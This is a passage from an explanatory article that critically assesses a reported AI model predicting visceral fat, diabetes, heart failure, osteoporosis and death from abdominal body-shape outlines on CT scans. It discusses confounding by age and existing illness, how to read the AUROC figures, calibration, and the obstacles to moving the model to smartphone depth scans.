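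CT studies also link visceral fat to disease, though in sicker people. A 2020 study linked visceral fat area to heart attack and stroke in 12,128 patients. They were 52 on average and had no major cardiovascular disease or cancer on record when they were scanned, yet RSNA reports 1,560 heart attacks and 938 strokes among them within five years. A heart attack rate of nearly 13% is very high for that age. Patients whose doctors order an abdominal CT are less healthy than the public, and some old or suspected heart attacks may also have been recorded as new ones. Either way, the absolute risks in this group would not apply to healthy people who scan themselves with a phone.

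In a large study of people without symptoms, the ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat was associated with later cardiovascular events and death. The review *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue* likewise cautions against treating this finding from one cohort as a general definition of metabolic disease.

Some of what a CT scan shows about fat probably can't be seen from the body's surface. RSNA's *AI Tool Measures Fat on CT to Spot Common Deadly Disorder* (2026) reported that measures of fat quality from abdominal CT scans were associated with the stages of cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome. Matuck, Blaha and colleagues (2025) describe this syndrome as a whole-body condition in which metabolic risk factors, kidney disease and cardiovascular disease make one another worse. The syndrome covers much of what the body-shape model tries to predict.

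Fat quality on CT usually means density, which can change when fat becomes inflamed. Two people with the same amount of fat in the same places would have the same outline even if one person's fat were inflamed. Fat quality was associated with stages that doctors had already defined clinically, which doesn't by itself show that it predicts disease.

Fat within the muscles poses the same problem. Sebastian Ziegelmayer and colleagues in Germany measured it in the muscles along the spine in 11,348 people with no known illness. They report in RSNA's *Hidden Muscle Fat Poses Danger to Heart, Metabolism* (2026) that people with more of it were more likely to have high blood pressure, abnormal blood sugar and unhealthy blood fats, even after adjustment for age, sex and physical activity. The study's sample images show people of about 44 with a BMI of about 21, some with lean back muscles and others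 with fatty ones. It is hard to see how a network could use the outline of the skin to tell them apart, except to the extent that muscle fat correlates with muscle size and visceral fat.

### Age and sex in the outline

Bodies change with age in ways that a surface scan can pick up. *Deep learning reveals relationships between muscle and adipose tissue* (Chaudhari, 2026) reports that, in CT scans of 10,835 people, muscle fell by 5% to 10% per decade and older adults had more visceral fat relative to subcutaneous fat. In the 66,608-person MRI study, subcutaneous fat shifted from the buttocks towards the chest as people aged, and visceral fat shifted from the pelvis up into the abdomen. Men gained more visceral fat and lost more muscle than women.

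Men and women of the same age also differ in shape. *Dual energy X-ray absorptiometry body composition reference values of limbs and trunk* (Hinton, Fan and colleagues, 2017) gives reference curves based on DXA scans of 15,908 Americans, and the male and female curves diverge during puberty. Oestrogen is part of the reason. According to researchers quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, it leads women before menopause to store more fat around the hips and thighs and less around the organs.

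A model can use such changes to estimate age. Chaudhry and colleagues' networks did so from the abdominal surface, to within about six years on average. Sex should be easier to predict than age because the pelvis and the pattern of fat differ so much between men and women. The RSNA team has not reported testing how well its 165 features predict either.

A model can appear fairly accurate by detecting age alone. For example, a group might be half 50-year-olds, 4% of whom have heart failure, and half 75-year-olds, 16% of whom do. If a model used body shape only to identify each person's age group, its AUROC would be 67%, because four-fifths of the people with heart failure are 75, compared with fewer than half of the people without it. Among people of the same age, the model would do no better than chance.

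Jung and colleagues adjusted their scores for age because body composition "may reflect body size or age instead of poor health". The body-shape model does not adjust for age. Without the patient's age, it can't be used to tell whether a 70-year-old's abdomen is unusual for someone that old.

Some of the RSNA results suggest that the model does more than estimate age. Hall reports that demographic information alone scored 55% for predicting visceral fat and body shape alone scored 89.3%. For subcutaneous fat, the scores were 29.9% and 92.9%. Hall doesn't name the statistic, but it is presumably R². Shape carries a lot of information about fat that age and sex do not. Visceral fat also follows age and sex much more closely than subcutaneous fat does, so a link between visceral fat and disease is particularly easy to confuse with the effect of ageing.

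The model also did less well on bone density and arterial calcium. Pyrros told Healthcare in Europe that age predicts both better than shape does. If the network could estimate age precisely from the body's outline, it could have used that estimate to predict them, so it probably recovers age only roughly. According to the same announcement, accuracy stayed high in both younger and older adults, which a model relying only on age could not achieve if the age bands were narrow. The bands are unpublished, however, and in a band as wide as "over 65", distinguishing a 66-year-old from a 90-year-old could still help such a model considerably.

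To the extent that the model is estimating age, it adds nothing for patients who can state theirs. It could also do harm if a doctor combined its output with an ordinary risk calculator. Most calculators for heart disease already include age and sex, so adding a body-shape score that partly reflects them would count them twice. This would overstate the risk for older patients and understate it for younger ones.

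### Illness that has already changed the body

Disease can also change the body's shape directly. Scarring of the liver raises pressure in the veins that feed it, which can cause litres of fluid to leak into the abdomen. Severe heart failure and kidney failure can cause the same swelling. Advanced cancer often wastes both fat and muscle. Fractured vertebrae shorten the trunk and push the belly forward, and long courses of steroid drugs move fat from the limbs to the abdomen.

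CT software doesn't count abdominal fluid as fat, because the fluid is close to water in density, but a network that receives only the body's outline might mistake a swollen abdomen for a fatty one and overestimate visceral fat. It could still correctly predict a high risk of heart failure or liver disease, since its training data would include other patients with swollen abdomens and those diagnoses.

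In kidney disease, the effect is strong enough to reverse the usual association between weight and death. Marques Vidas and colleagues describe pooled studies of kidney patients in which a higher BMI appeared to protect against death, while a high waist-to-hip ratio predicted it. They attribute this largely to the fact that BMI doesn't distinguish muscle from visceral fat. Patients close to death have often lost muscle and weight, which makes a higher weight look protective. A network trained to predict death from such patients could learn to associate both a deep, round abdomen and a wasted one with higher risk, even though the round abdomen might be a sign of a heart attack ten years away and the wasted one of a death that the patient's doctors already expect.

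Everyone in the RSNA training set had a CT scan, usually because a doctor was checking for a medical problem. If a fair number of them died of that illness within months, the model's accuracy in predicting death would partly come from recognising people who were already gravely ill. The team has not reported the causes of death or how soon after the scan people died.

Researchers can test for this by scoring existing and later disease separately. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a CT study that did so for diabetes. About 6% of the participants had diabetes at the start, and the figure was 9% at a median follow-up of seven years. In women, an index of visceral fat scored 0.82 both for identifying existing diabetes and for predicting new cases. In men, it scored 0.70 and 0.68. (The score for new cases is a version of AUROC that takes account of when each case occurred.)

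Visceral fat measured on CT predicted future diabetes about as well as it identified existing diabetes, which would be surprising if the extra fat were mainly a result of the disease. This is encouraging for the body-shape model's diabetes predictions, but it doesn't settle the same question for heart failure or death, where illness changes the body much more.

Late detection can still be useful if a body scan prompts some people with undiagnosed conditions to see a doctor. In Ziegelmayer's study of people with no known illness, examinations found high blood pressure in 16.2%, abnormal blood sugar in 8.5% and unhealthy blood fats in 45.9%. But a high score should then lead to a blood pressure reading or a blood test rather than advice about a risk in the distant future. Patients have usually already noticed conditions that visibly swell or waste the body, so a scan would not detect them early.

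### How to tell the explanations apart

Visceral fat, age and existing illness probably contribute in different proportions to the prediction of each outcome. Visceral fat probably matters most for type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, given the evidence from people who were healthy at the time of their scans. Age probably contributes most to the prediction of death. Existing illness could well explain much of the results for heart failure and for liver and kidney disease. The RSNA team could check most of this without collecting new scans.

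The team could measure the influence of age and sex by training a second model on age and sex alone, and a third on age, sex and shape. The third model's improvement over the second would be what shape adds. The team could also recalculate each AUROC using only pairs of people of the same sex and nearly the same age. In the example of the 50- and 75-year-olds, that would reduce the AUROC from 67% to 50%. If the real AUROC for heart failure fell only slightly, age could not be the main explanation.

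The team could find out how much of the remainder is due to visceral fat by using the CT measurements it already has for every patient. It would predict each disease from age, sex and measured visceral fat, then add the 165 features and see whether the predictions improved. If they didn't, visceral fat would be enough to explain what shape contributes. An improvement would mean that the outline also reflects something else, such as muscle loss or fluid, though a small one would be hard to interpret because the features might only be correcting errors in the CT measurement of fat.

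To test whether the model predicts future disease or detects existing disease, the team would count only new diagnoses, preferably excluding those made in the first year or two after the scan, when the disease was probably already present but unrecorded. It would also exclude deaths in that period. If the AUROC then fell from 80% to 65%, that would mean the model had mostly been recognising people who were already ill. This test is less decisive for type 2 diabetes, which can go unnoticed for many years.

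None of these analyses would show that lowering a person's score lowers their risk. To test that, researchers would have to scan people repeatedly during a trial of a weight-loss treatment and compare changes in estimated fat with changes on CT or MRI and with later disease. They would need to track muscle in particular, because a patient's abdomen may shrink from losing either fat or muscle, and a body-shape model that treated every smaller outline as an improvement would miss the muscle loss. Jakob Weiss, senior author of the 66,608-person study, suggested to RSNA that MRI measurements could help doctors distinguish wanted fat loss from unwanted muscle loss in patients taking GLP-1 drugs.

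## How accurate the predictions were

The RSNA team tested the model on 24,913 CT scans from Stanford University, slightly more than it had used for training. AUROCs ranged from 72% for type 2 diabetes to 95.1% for visceral obesity. These results are good evidence that the outline of the abdomen indicates how much fat is inside it, but weaker evidence that the model predicts disease better than a doctor who knows a patient's age, sex and waist size, because RSNA's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

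### The Stanford scans

The scans come from the Merlin Abdominal CT Dataset, which *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced together with an AI model of the same name. The dataset contains 25,494 scans of 18,317 patients, according to *Merlin Plus*, a set of organ annotations for the same scans. All the patients had a CT at Stanford Hospital's emergency department between 2012 and 2018. The researchers found the scans by searching for the billing codes for CT of the abdomen, the pelvis or both.

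Billing codes show which scan a patient had but not why. Emergency doctors typically order an abdominal CT for severe pain, an injury, or a suspected kidney stone or appendicitis. Many of these patients were presumably fairly healthy until that day, while others were already seriously ill.

*CT-IDP* (2026), a study of disease classification on abdominal CT, reports that the Stanford patients had an average age of 53.8 and that 56% were women. In the collection that Chaudhry and colleagues described, which probably supplied the training data, the average age was 55.3 and 56.8% were women. Ages vary more at Stanford (a standard deviation of 19.5 years, compared with 16.5), and a wider range of ages makes any disease that becomes more common with age easier to predict.

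The RSNA team used 581 fewer scans than the dataset contains and doesn't explain why in its announcement. Some of the unused scans may have shown only the pelvis, not the waist.

It is also unclear which diagnoses the team used. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* reports that the Merlin model learned from more than 15,000 scans and nearly 1 million diagnosis codes, so Stanford has these codes for many of the patients. The public version apparently lacks the codes Chaudhry and colleagues needed. PYCAD, a medical-imaging company, lists labels for disease within five years in the public release. The RSNA team could have used those labels or obtained codes from Stanford, where one member works.

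The external test is the strongest part of the study. Chaudhry and colleagues had called testing at another site "a key next step" because differences in how hospitals scan patients could change the traced outline. The RSNA team ran such a test on patients from a different state and a different kind of institution. But the same team built and tested the model, so nobody outside it has yet confirmed the results.

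The large test also makes the figures precise. Chaudhry and colleagues tested their networks on about 2,350 scans and had a 95% confidence interval of 81.6% to 86.1% for predicting death. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of scans, so with 24,913 scans and a similar death rate, it would extend less than one percentage point either side of the estimate. Repeat scans of the same patients would widen it slightly. Chance therefore explains very little of the results, but a large test can't correct for poor labels or an unrepresentative group of patients.

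### The reported results

Hall gives AUROCs for five outcomes. For kidney disease and high blood pressure, Healthcare in Europe says only that the model performed well.

| Outcome | AUROC on the Stanford scans | Best AUROC in Chaudhry and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral obesity | 95.1% | Not tested |
| Osteoporosis | 83.6% | Not tested |
| Death | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Heart failure | 79.9% | Not tested |
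| Type 2 diabetes | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| Kidney disease | No figure given | Not tested |
| High blood pressure | No figure given | Not tested |

The model also predicts liver outcomes, but the announcement gives no results for them. It does include diabetes, at 72%, which suggests that the team didn't publicise only the best of its 13 outcomes.

The results for death and diabetes are 3.8 and 2.2 points below those of the earlier networks, which Chaudhry and colleagues tested on patients from the same company that supplied their training data. Models usually lose some accuracy at a new hospital, and a loss of this size would be small. But the two studies also used different models and possibly different definitions of disease, which could explain some of the difference. The RSNA team could show how much accuracy its model lost at the new hospital by publishing its AUROCs for patients from the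 original institution.

The gap between an AUROC of 95% and one of 80% is larger than it may look. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without a condition, an AUROC of 95.1% means that the two groups' averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart. At 80% they are 1.2 apart, and at 72% they are 0.8 apart. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by a little under two standard deviations.

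Visceral obesity also differs from the other outcomes because it is defined as having more visceral fat than some cut-off, so a model that estimates visceral fat well will almost automatically identify visceral obesity well. The announcement doesn't give the cut-off. The 95.1% figure includes many easy comparisons between very lean and very obese people, and accuracy near the cut-off will be lower.

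### Predicting fat from shape and from demographics

Hall also compares how well body shape and demographic information predict the amount of fat measured on CT.

| Measurement | Body shape alone | Demographic information alone |
|---|---|---|
| Subcutaneous fat | 92.9% | 29.9% |
| Total fat | 95.3% | 25.7% |
| Visceral fat | 89.3% | 55.0% |

Hall gives these figures before turning to the external test, so they may describe patients from the institution that supplied the training data. The article doesn't name the statistic, but it can't be AUROC, because values of 29.9% and 25.7% would mean that ranking people by demographic information is much less accurate than ranking them at random.

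R² is the most common measure of accuracy for predictions of a quantity such as fat, but the figures could also be correlation coefficients, which are higher than R² for the same predictions. For example, a correlation of 0.893 corresponds to an R² of about 80%.

The demographic figures seem somewhat more consistent with correlations than with R². In Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, subcutaneous fat averaged 218 square centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111. For sex alone to give an R² of 29.9%, women would need to average about 123 square centimetres more than men, or nearly twice the men's average. For a correlation of 0.299, the difference would be about 67, which is easier to believe. Age could also contribute, but probably not enough to bring R² to 29.9%. Reading the figures as R² is therefore a fairly uncertain inference.

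Visceral fat in the same collection averaged 147 square centimetres, with a standard deviation of 105, so the model's typical error would be about 34 square centimetres if 89.3% is R², or about 47 if it is a correlation. Either error would be small enough to distinguish a person with little visceral fat from one with a lot, but too large to detect a modest change in one patient.

The model also seems to estimate total fat more accurately than the split between subcutaneous and visceral fat. If the reported figures are R² values, typical errors would be about 30 square centimetres for subcutaneous fat, 34 for visceral fat and 38 for their total. If the errors for the two types were independent, the typical error in the total would be 45. The lower figure of 38 implies that when the model overestimates one type, it tends to underestimate the other.

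Whichever statistic Hall used, shape predicts fat far better than demographic information does. This supports Pyrros's claim that the method gets close to CT-level information, at least for fat. But the demographic information was a weak baseline. It almost certainly included facts such as age and sex but left out the measurements doctors already use to judge how fat someone is. Weight is so closely related to total fat that including BMI would have raised the score far above 25.7%.

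### Differences by sex and age

Healthcare in Europe reports that the model was slightly more accurate in women than in men, and in younger adults than in older ones, but that accuracy remained high in every group. It gives no accuracy figures for the individual groups.

Accuracy seems to differ between men and women mainly because the link between shape and disease differs by sex, and in a different way for each disease. Phelan suggests that the 57% share of women in the training data might explain the differences, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. That share would still leave about 10,000 scans of men, which is plenty to learn from. Chaudhry and colleagues' networks also learned from a group with 57% women, and they did better in men on several tasks. For chronic lung disease, their AUROC was 80.2% in men and 74.0% in women. For diabetes with chronic complications, it was 77.3%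 in men and 82.4% in women.

The lower accuracy in older adults could have a similar explanation. Older people without a diagnosis of heart failure often have other illnesses that affect their shape, so they are harder to distinguish from people who have it. The lower accuracy matters because many of the 13 outcomes mostly affect older people.

The announcement doesn't report accuracy by race or ethnicity. People of South Asian descent tend to have more visceral fat at a given waist size than people of European descent, so a model trained mostly on one group could consistently underestimate or overestimate visceral fat in another. It would also be useful to know how accurate the model is in people with a normal BMI, since doctors are least likely to suspect excess visceral fat in them.

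### Why osteoporosis scored well

The model's second-highest reported AUROC was 83.6%, for osteoporosis, in which bones lose density and break easily. The model estimated bone density itself less well, and Pyrros considers age a better predictor of it. A model can be good at identifying people who probably have osteoporosis and still be poor at estimating how dense their bones are.

Suppose a model can only sort 1,000 patients into two groups by build, and gives everyone in a group the same score. The first group is 200 people with the slight, stooped build typical of old age, and the second is everyone else. Bone density averages 110 Hounsfield units in the first group and 158 in the second, and 30% of the first group have osteoporosis, compared with 4% of the second.

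The first group contains 60 of the 92 people with osteoporosis but only 140 of the 908 without it, which gives an AUROC of 75%. The model estimates bone density poorly. If density has a standard deviation of 44 units across all 1,000 people, as it does in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, R² is 19%. The model gives everyone in the first group an estimate of 110, including people whose true density is 70 or 150.

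A model with finer scores could reach the reported AUROC without being much better at estimating density. In the same collection, 14.7% of patients had osteoporosis. If those patients were the ones with the lowest bone density, and the measurements followed bell curves, an R² of about 43% would be enough for an AUROC of 83.6%. The typical error would still be about 33 units.

Calcium in the arteries also seems much harder to estimate exactly than to classify as probably high, because the Agatston score that measures it can be anywhere from zero to 37,152. Pyrros calls it hard to predict from shape, but Chaudhry and colleagues' best network had an AUROC of 84.8% for identifying patients with a score above 1,000.

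The way doctors diagnose osteoporosis may also have made it easier to predict. US doctors routinely offer DXA scans to women aged 65 and over, and much less often to men or younger women. A 70-year-old woman is therefore more likely to be diagnosed than a 70-year-old man with equally weak bones. If the team took its labels from medical records, the labels would partly reflect age and sex, which a model can partly infer from body shape.

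The 83.6% can't be interpreted without knowing how well age and sex alone would predict risk in the same patients. Body shape would add a lot if age and sex alone reached 70%, but almost nothing if they reached 82%. Pyrros's remark about age suggests that body shape may add little. For patients who are having a CT anyway, a more direct method is to have software identify low bone density from the scan itself, which RSNA's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* (2026) reports it can do.

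### The missing comparison with simpler measurements

Neither Hall nor the announcement reports how well age, sex, BMI and waist size together would predict any of the diseases in the table. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, whose authors include several members of the RSNA team, found that demographic information alone had an AUROC of 74% for type 2 diabetes, higher than the body-shape model's 72%. The two studies had different patients, so this doesn't prove that the body-shape model is worse than demographic information, but 72% is not obviously an improvement.

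Chaudhry and colleagues' results suggest that detecting patients' sex can by itself raise a network's AUROC. Their network for identifying patients who had already had a heart attack had an AUROC of 73.2% overall, but 72.4% among men and 69.9% among women. The overall figure is probably higher than both because heart attacks are more common in men, so detecting sex helps the network rank a man against a woman. The differences are small, and chance may have contributed to them.

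*Beyond BMI* (Zhou, Charton and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, makes a better comparison because it reports how well age, sex and BMI alone identify people with insulin resistance. Those three had an AUROC of 69.2%. Adding body composition estimated from phone images raised it by 6.8 points to 76.0%, while adding DXA measurements instead raised it to 77.3%, so the phone provided most of the improvement that a clinical scan would have. Without the 69.2% baseline, a reader might have credited body composition with the whole difference between 76.0% and 50%, the AUROC of random guessing. The test included only 132 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

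The RSNA team could make much of this comparison with data it already has. The 165 features include circumferences, so the team could train a model on age, sex and one circumference near the navel, then see how much the other features improve the predictions. A comparison with BMI would require heights and weights, which might be missing for some patients. The team could also test a model that uses the CT biomarkers to see how much accuracy is lost by measuring only the outside of the body, and whether "close to CT-level" applies to predicting disease as well as estimating fat.

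There is reason to expect body shape to improve on predictions from age and sex alone. Shape predicts fat much better than demographic information does, and earlier MRI research found that visceral fat helps predict risk even when BMI and waist size are known. Chaudhry and colleagues' networks also did poorly on cancer, with a best AUROC of 59.1% for a category that includes breast and prostate cancer. Those cancers become more common with age, so a network that had learned only to recognise older patients might have done better. This suggests that the networks learned more than age, but the evidence is weak because cancer patients of all ages have CT scans. The team still needs to show what shape adds to age and sex.

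### Present disease and future disease

The model probably learned mainly from diagnoses patients already had when they were scanned, so its AUROC of 79.9% for heart failure may mostly reflect how well it detects existing disease.

The Stanford data could support a test of whether a model can predict future disease. According to NIH, the Merlin researchers tested whether their model could predict which healthy patients would develop a chronic disease within five years. If the RSNA team used the same labels, 72% for type 2 diabetes would be more impressive than it looks, because the model would have identified patients before they developed it. If the team used existing diagnoses, the 72% would be weak evidence that the model can predict future diabetes.

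A full paper should report how accurately the model predicted death within fixed periods, such as one year and five years, to separate patients who were already gravely ill from people at long-term risk.

Missing diagnoses could make the model look worse than it is. Emergency patients often get their regular care elsewhere, so Stanford's records may not show that they have diabetes. If 10% of the patients recorded as free of diabetes actually have it, and they have the same range of body shapes as diagnosed patients, the model can do no better than chance at telling these undiagnosed patients from diagnosed ones. A reported AUROC of 72% would then correspond to a true figure of about 74%. The team could reasonably argue that missing diagnoses make its results conservative, unless doctors are more likely to look for diabetes in people with large abdomens. In that case, the diagnoses would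 be biased towards the shapes the model already rates as high-risk.

### Whether the probabilities are accurate

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The announcement includes no calibration results. Chaudhry and colleagues left calibration of their own networks to future work.

A model that was perfectly calibrated on its training patients could still be badly wrong in a population where the disease is more or less common. In Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, 44.6% of patients had type 2 diabetes. If a model trained on these patients gave someone a 50% chance of having it, the correct probability for a person with the same shape in a population where only 10% of people have diabetes would be about 12%. This assumes that diabetes is related to shape in the same way in both groups.

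Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC. Researchers can adjust a model's probabilities to match the frequency of disease in a new population without changing how it ranks people, but they need a representative sample of that population with reliable diagnoses. The RSNA team could check calibration on the Stanford scans by grouping patients by predicted risk and counting how many in each group had the disease. Even if the model is well calibrated for emergency department patients, it may not be for people who use it in a pharmacy or at home.

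### CT patients and the general public

The team wants to use the model on people who would never otherwise have a CT, but it has reported results only for people who had one. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025), a review of public abdominal CT collections, discusses selection bias, which arises when the people in a dataset differ from those the model will be used on. The difference is large here, since 23.1% of patients in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection had already had a heart attack and 53.7% had high blood pressure.

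The model might rank members of the public more accurately than hospital patients or less accurately, and it is hard to predict which. Hospital patients with heart failure often have an advanced form that has changed their bodies, which makes them easier to recognise. More cases in the general public would be mild, which could lower the AUROC. But members of the public without heart failure would also be healthier than emergency patients without it, who may have a swollen abdomen for some other reason. That would make people with and without heart failure easier to tell apart, which could raise the AUROC.

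Chaudhari offers some support for using hospital scans to study the wider population. In people who had routine abdominal CTs, muscle and fat changed with age much as earlier research had found, and Chaudhari concludes that these patients are representative of the general population. However, that analysis covered only 10,835 people without a cancer diagnosis, out of 23,508 in the dataset. Similar average trends in muscle and fat also don't mean that diseases are equally common or severe in these patients and the general population.

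There is better evidence that the link between body shape and fat holds outside hospitals. *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* used data from the Fenland study of 12,435 British adults. The researchers fitted 3D body models to outlines from DXA scans and basic body measurements, then used the models to predict body composition. At follow-up, the predictions for every measure had correlations above 0.86 with the DXA results. The method differs from the RSNA team's and benefits from the extra measurements, but the results make it likely that a body-shape model could estimate fat reasonably well in the general public. To test predictions of heart failure, kidney disease and death in that population, the RSNA team would need to scan people who were not seeking care and follow them for several years.

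## From CT outlines to phone scans

Hall reports a 95.1% AUROC for visceral obesity. That result, like all the model's other published results, comes from skin outlines that software traced on CT scans. The people the team wants to reach would get a phone scan instead. A phone is a different instrument, the person is often in a different posture, and the camera captures only one side of the body at a time. Any of these differences could alter the 165 measurements, and the model would treat the change as a real difference in the person's body.

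The team has built a smartphone prototype that captures and analyses a 3D scan of the abdomen in a fraction of a second, according to Healthcare in Europe. The team has not published accuracy figures for the prototype. The best evidence on phone scanning comes from other groups, who have compared phone images of volunteers with DXA scans.

### How a phone measures depth

A 3D sensor measures distance directly, so it can distinguish a small person nearby from a large person farther away, which an ordinary photograph can't do. One kind, the time-of-flight sensor, sends out infrared light and times its return. Light takes about 6.7 billionths of a second to reach a person one metre away and come back. To measure depth to within a centimetre, the sensor has to time that trip to within about 67 trillionths of a second.

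Other sensors project a pattern of infrared dots, and a camera slightly to one side records where the dots land. A dot shifts further when the surface is nearer. The distance to the surface is z = fb/d, where b is the gap between projector and camera, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose the gap is 2.5 centimetres and the focal length is 600 pixels. A belly 50 centimetres away shifts a dot by 30 pixels, and one 51 centimetres away shifts it by 29.4. At one metre, the same centimetre of depth changes the shift by only 0.15 pixels. Doubling the distance makes depth about four times harder to measure, so the phone has to be fairly close.

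RSNA does not specify what kind of sensor the prototype uses. Chaudhry and colleagues suggested that lidar, the time-of-flight sensor in some iPhones, could capture suitable surfaces, but noted that early versions had difficulty capturing the complex shape of the torso.

Both kinds of sensor produce a depth map, which gives a distance for each pixel. Software combines each distance with the direction of its pixel to place a point in space, then joins the points into a surface. The software could then slice that surface the same way the RSNA team slices its CT meshes.

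Random errors in the distances are a fairly small problem because each slice passes through many points and the errors mostly cancel, but consistent errors don't cancel. The elliptical waist in the earlier example was 38 centimetres wide and 25 deep. If a phone overstated the depth by one centimetre, the cross-section would measure 776 square centimetres instead of 746. The extra 30 square centimetres is about a fifth of the average visceral fat area in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection.

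### Clothing, breathing and posture

Cloth is much less dense than skin, so software can usually ignore a hospital gown on a CT scan, but a phone's infrared light mostly bounces off the cloth. A shirt 5 millimetres off the skin all round would add about 3 centimetres to the same waist and 50 square centimetres to its cross-section. People could lift their shirts at home, but fewer would want to in a pharmacy.

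Breathing also changes the outline, because the diaphragm pushes the organs down and the belly out when a person inhales. Technicians usually ask CT patients to hold their breath, which makes the training outlines more consistent. A phone scan that takes a fraction of a second avoids blur, but it could happen at any point in a breath. Many people also pull in their stomachs when someone points a camera at them. An app could ask them to breathe out and relax, or average several scans.

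Posture is probably the largest change. CT patients usually lie face up with their arms raised, so gravity flattens the belly and the table flattens the back. When they stand, the belly moves forward and down, the back regains its curve, and the arms may hide the sides of the waist. A slice at navel height may contain different tissue than it did in the CT scanner.

*Evaluation of body shape as a human body composition assessment* tested an extreme change in posture by scanning 30 people standing and upside down with the same three-camera scanner. Estimates of total fat typically differed by about 2 kilograms between the two postures, and estimates of lean tissue by 2.7 kilograms. Standing up after lying down is a much smaller change, but the experiment shows that a shift in soft tissue alone can alter software's estimates of body composition.

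### What the simulations tested

The RSNA team simulated two of these changes. Healthcare in Europe reports that using only the front of the body reduced accuracy very little, and that whether the person was standing or lying down made no difference. It gives no figures for either result.

The result for the front of the body is plausible. In the earlier example of two people with 100-centimetre waists, the shallower abdomen extends 12.5 centimetres in front of its widest point and the deeper one 15.3, so the front half is enough to distinguish them. Chaudhry and colleagues' results also support it. They drew every depth picture from one fixed camera position, so their networks had data on only the side of the body facing the camera, and still reached an AUROC of 83.9% for predicting death.

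However, a phone camera captures less than the front half, because from 50 centimetres away the curve of the abdomen hides the widest point of the waist. It would capture only the front 10.0 centimetres of the shallower abdomen and 11.7 of the deeper one, so the difference between them would shrink from 2.8 centimetres to 1.7. If the team's simulation cut each outline at its widest point, the model received more information than a phone could supply.

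A person could turn around to show their back, but the scan would take longer and the body would move between views. Scanning people while they lie on a firm surface might work better. The sensor would capture both the surface and the belly, so software could measure the belly's height above the surface, which is the sagittal abdominal diameter.

The posture result is harder to assess. Every patient in the data was presumably lying down, so the team must have altered the outlines by computer to imitate standing, or removed measurements that depend on posture. If the software moved the belly less than gravity does, the model could pass the test and still fail on people who are standing.

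A simulation like this is most useful for ruling out a bad idea before recruiting participants. If hiding the back had reduced the AUROC for visceral obesity from 95% to 70%, the team could have abandoned one-sided scans. A good result shows that the front surface contains enough information when the measurements are nearly perfect. The team could make the test harder by adding realistic sensor errors, a layer of cloth and different stages of breathing, but it would still miss any problem they hadn't thought to include.

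### The planned study of phone scans and CT

The team next plans to compare smartphone scans with CT measurements in the same patients. RSNA has not announced how many patients will take part or when the study will start.

The most informative design would compare the two methods in stages. The team could first check whether the phone and the CT scan give the same widths, depths and circumferences, and then whether the model's fat estimates from the phone match the fat on the CT. If the phone's measurements were right but the fat estimates were wrong, the error would come from the model. If the measurements were wrong, scanning each patient lying and standing, with and without a shirt, would help find the cause.

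A paired study will probably be too small to test the disease predictions directly. If a disease affects 10% of patients, there would be only 30 cases among 300. But the team could run the model on both outlines of each patient and compare the predicted probabilities. If the two probabilities nearly always agreed, the Stanford results should also hold for phone scans of similar patients, though not necessarily for scans of the general public.

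The team may also have to retrain the model on phone scans. The paired study could supply the training data if the team sets aside some patients for testing.

### Body scanners and silhouettes

Researchers were estimating body composition from the body's surface well before the RSNA study. In the Shape Up! studies, John Shepherd, Steven Heymsfield and colleagues compared 3D optical scans of volunteers with DXA. One common method describes each body as an average shape plus a set of adjustments, such as one that makes the whole body taller or rounder. Researchers then fit a statistical model that relates the adjustments to fat and muscle.

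The samples were small. *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape*, by Shepherd, Heymsfield and others, lists three earlier studies of 322, 407 and 501 people. Optical scanning also requires a dedicated machine, though one cheaper than a CT or MRI scanner.

These scanners measure the body's surface well. The review *Digital Biometry as an Obesity Diagnosis Tool* reports that several studies found them about as accurate as a tape measure for waist and hip size. Trunk volumes from one commercial scanner matched those from DXA with an R² of 98%. Volume is much easier to estimate than visceral fat, though, because the surface determines the volume but gives only indirect evidence of what is inside.

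In 2022, Klarqvist and colleagues avoided small samples by using MRI scans from the UK Biobank. They reduced each scan to two outlines, front and side, and trained a model to estimate body fat, including visceral fat, from them. As with the RSNA model, the outlines came from people lying in a medical scanner, so good results don't show that a photograph or a phone scan would work as well.

Other researchers have tried to identify disease from body scans. Health Imaging's *AI tool predicts metabolic disease using 3D body scans* describes a Mayo Clinic study of metabolic syndrome, which doctors diagnose when a person has at least three of five conditions: abdominal obesity, high blood pressure, high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol and high fasting blood sugar. A body scan can detect abdominal obesity almost directly, so the syndrome should be easier for a model to identify than a disease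 whose definition doesn't include body shape.

### The same people measured by DXA outline and by phone

*Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* contains the closest existing comparison to the planned RSNA study. The researchers estimated the body composition of 119 people in two ways. One used the outline from a DXA scan plus height, waist and hip measurements. The other used a phone app that builds a 3D body from four photographs.

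The phone estimates were clearly worse for visceral fat. Their correlation with DXA was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the DXA outlines, and the typical error rose from 0.19 to 0.29 kilograms. That is a large error in a group whose visceral fat averaged 0.5 kilograms.

Some of the loss probably came from the missing tape measurements. The app estimated the waist from photographs, and for 95% of people its estimate fell between 7.4 centimetres below and 12.4 centimetres above the tape measurement. A depth sensor should do better because it measures real distances. Better software can also help. *Beyond Body Mass Index* compared a different 3D phone app with a trained expert using a tape and found small differences across six circumferences, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of matching the exact place where the expert put the tape.

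The British Fenland data also show that full 3D body shape is only slightly better than tape measurements for estimating visceral fat. Among 6,102 adults, height and weight accounted for 70% of the variation in visceral fat. Adding waist and hip size raised this to 79%, while adding the full 3D shape instead raised it to 80%.

This is a fairly weak test of what shape can add, because the researchers built each 3D body from a flat outline and the same tape measurements. The shape could contain little new information about abdominal depth, which a real 3D scan would measure. Even so, a phone scan only one percentage point better than a tape would have little practical value, except for people who can't or won't measure themselves properly.

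### Google's PhotoScan

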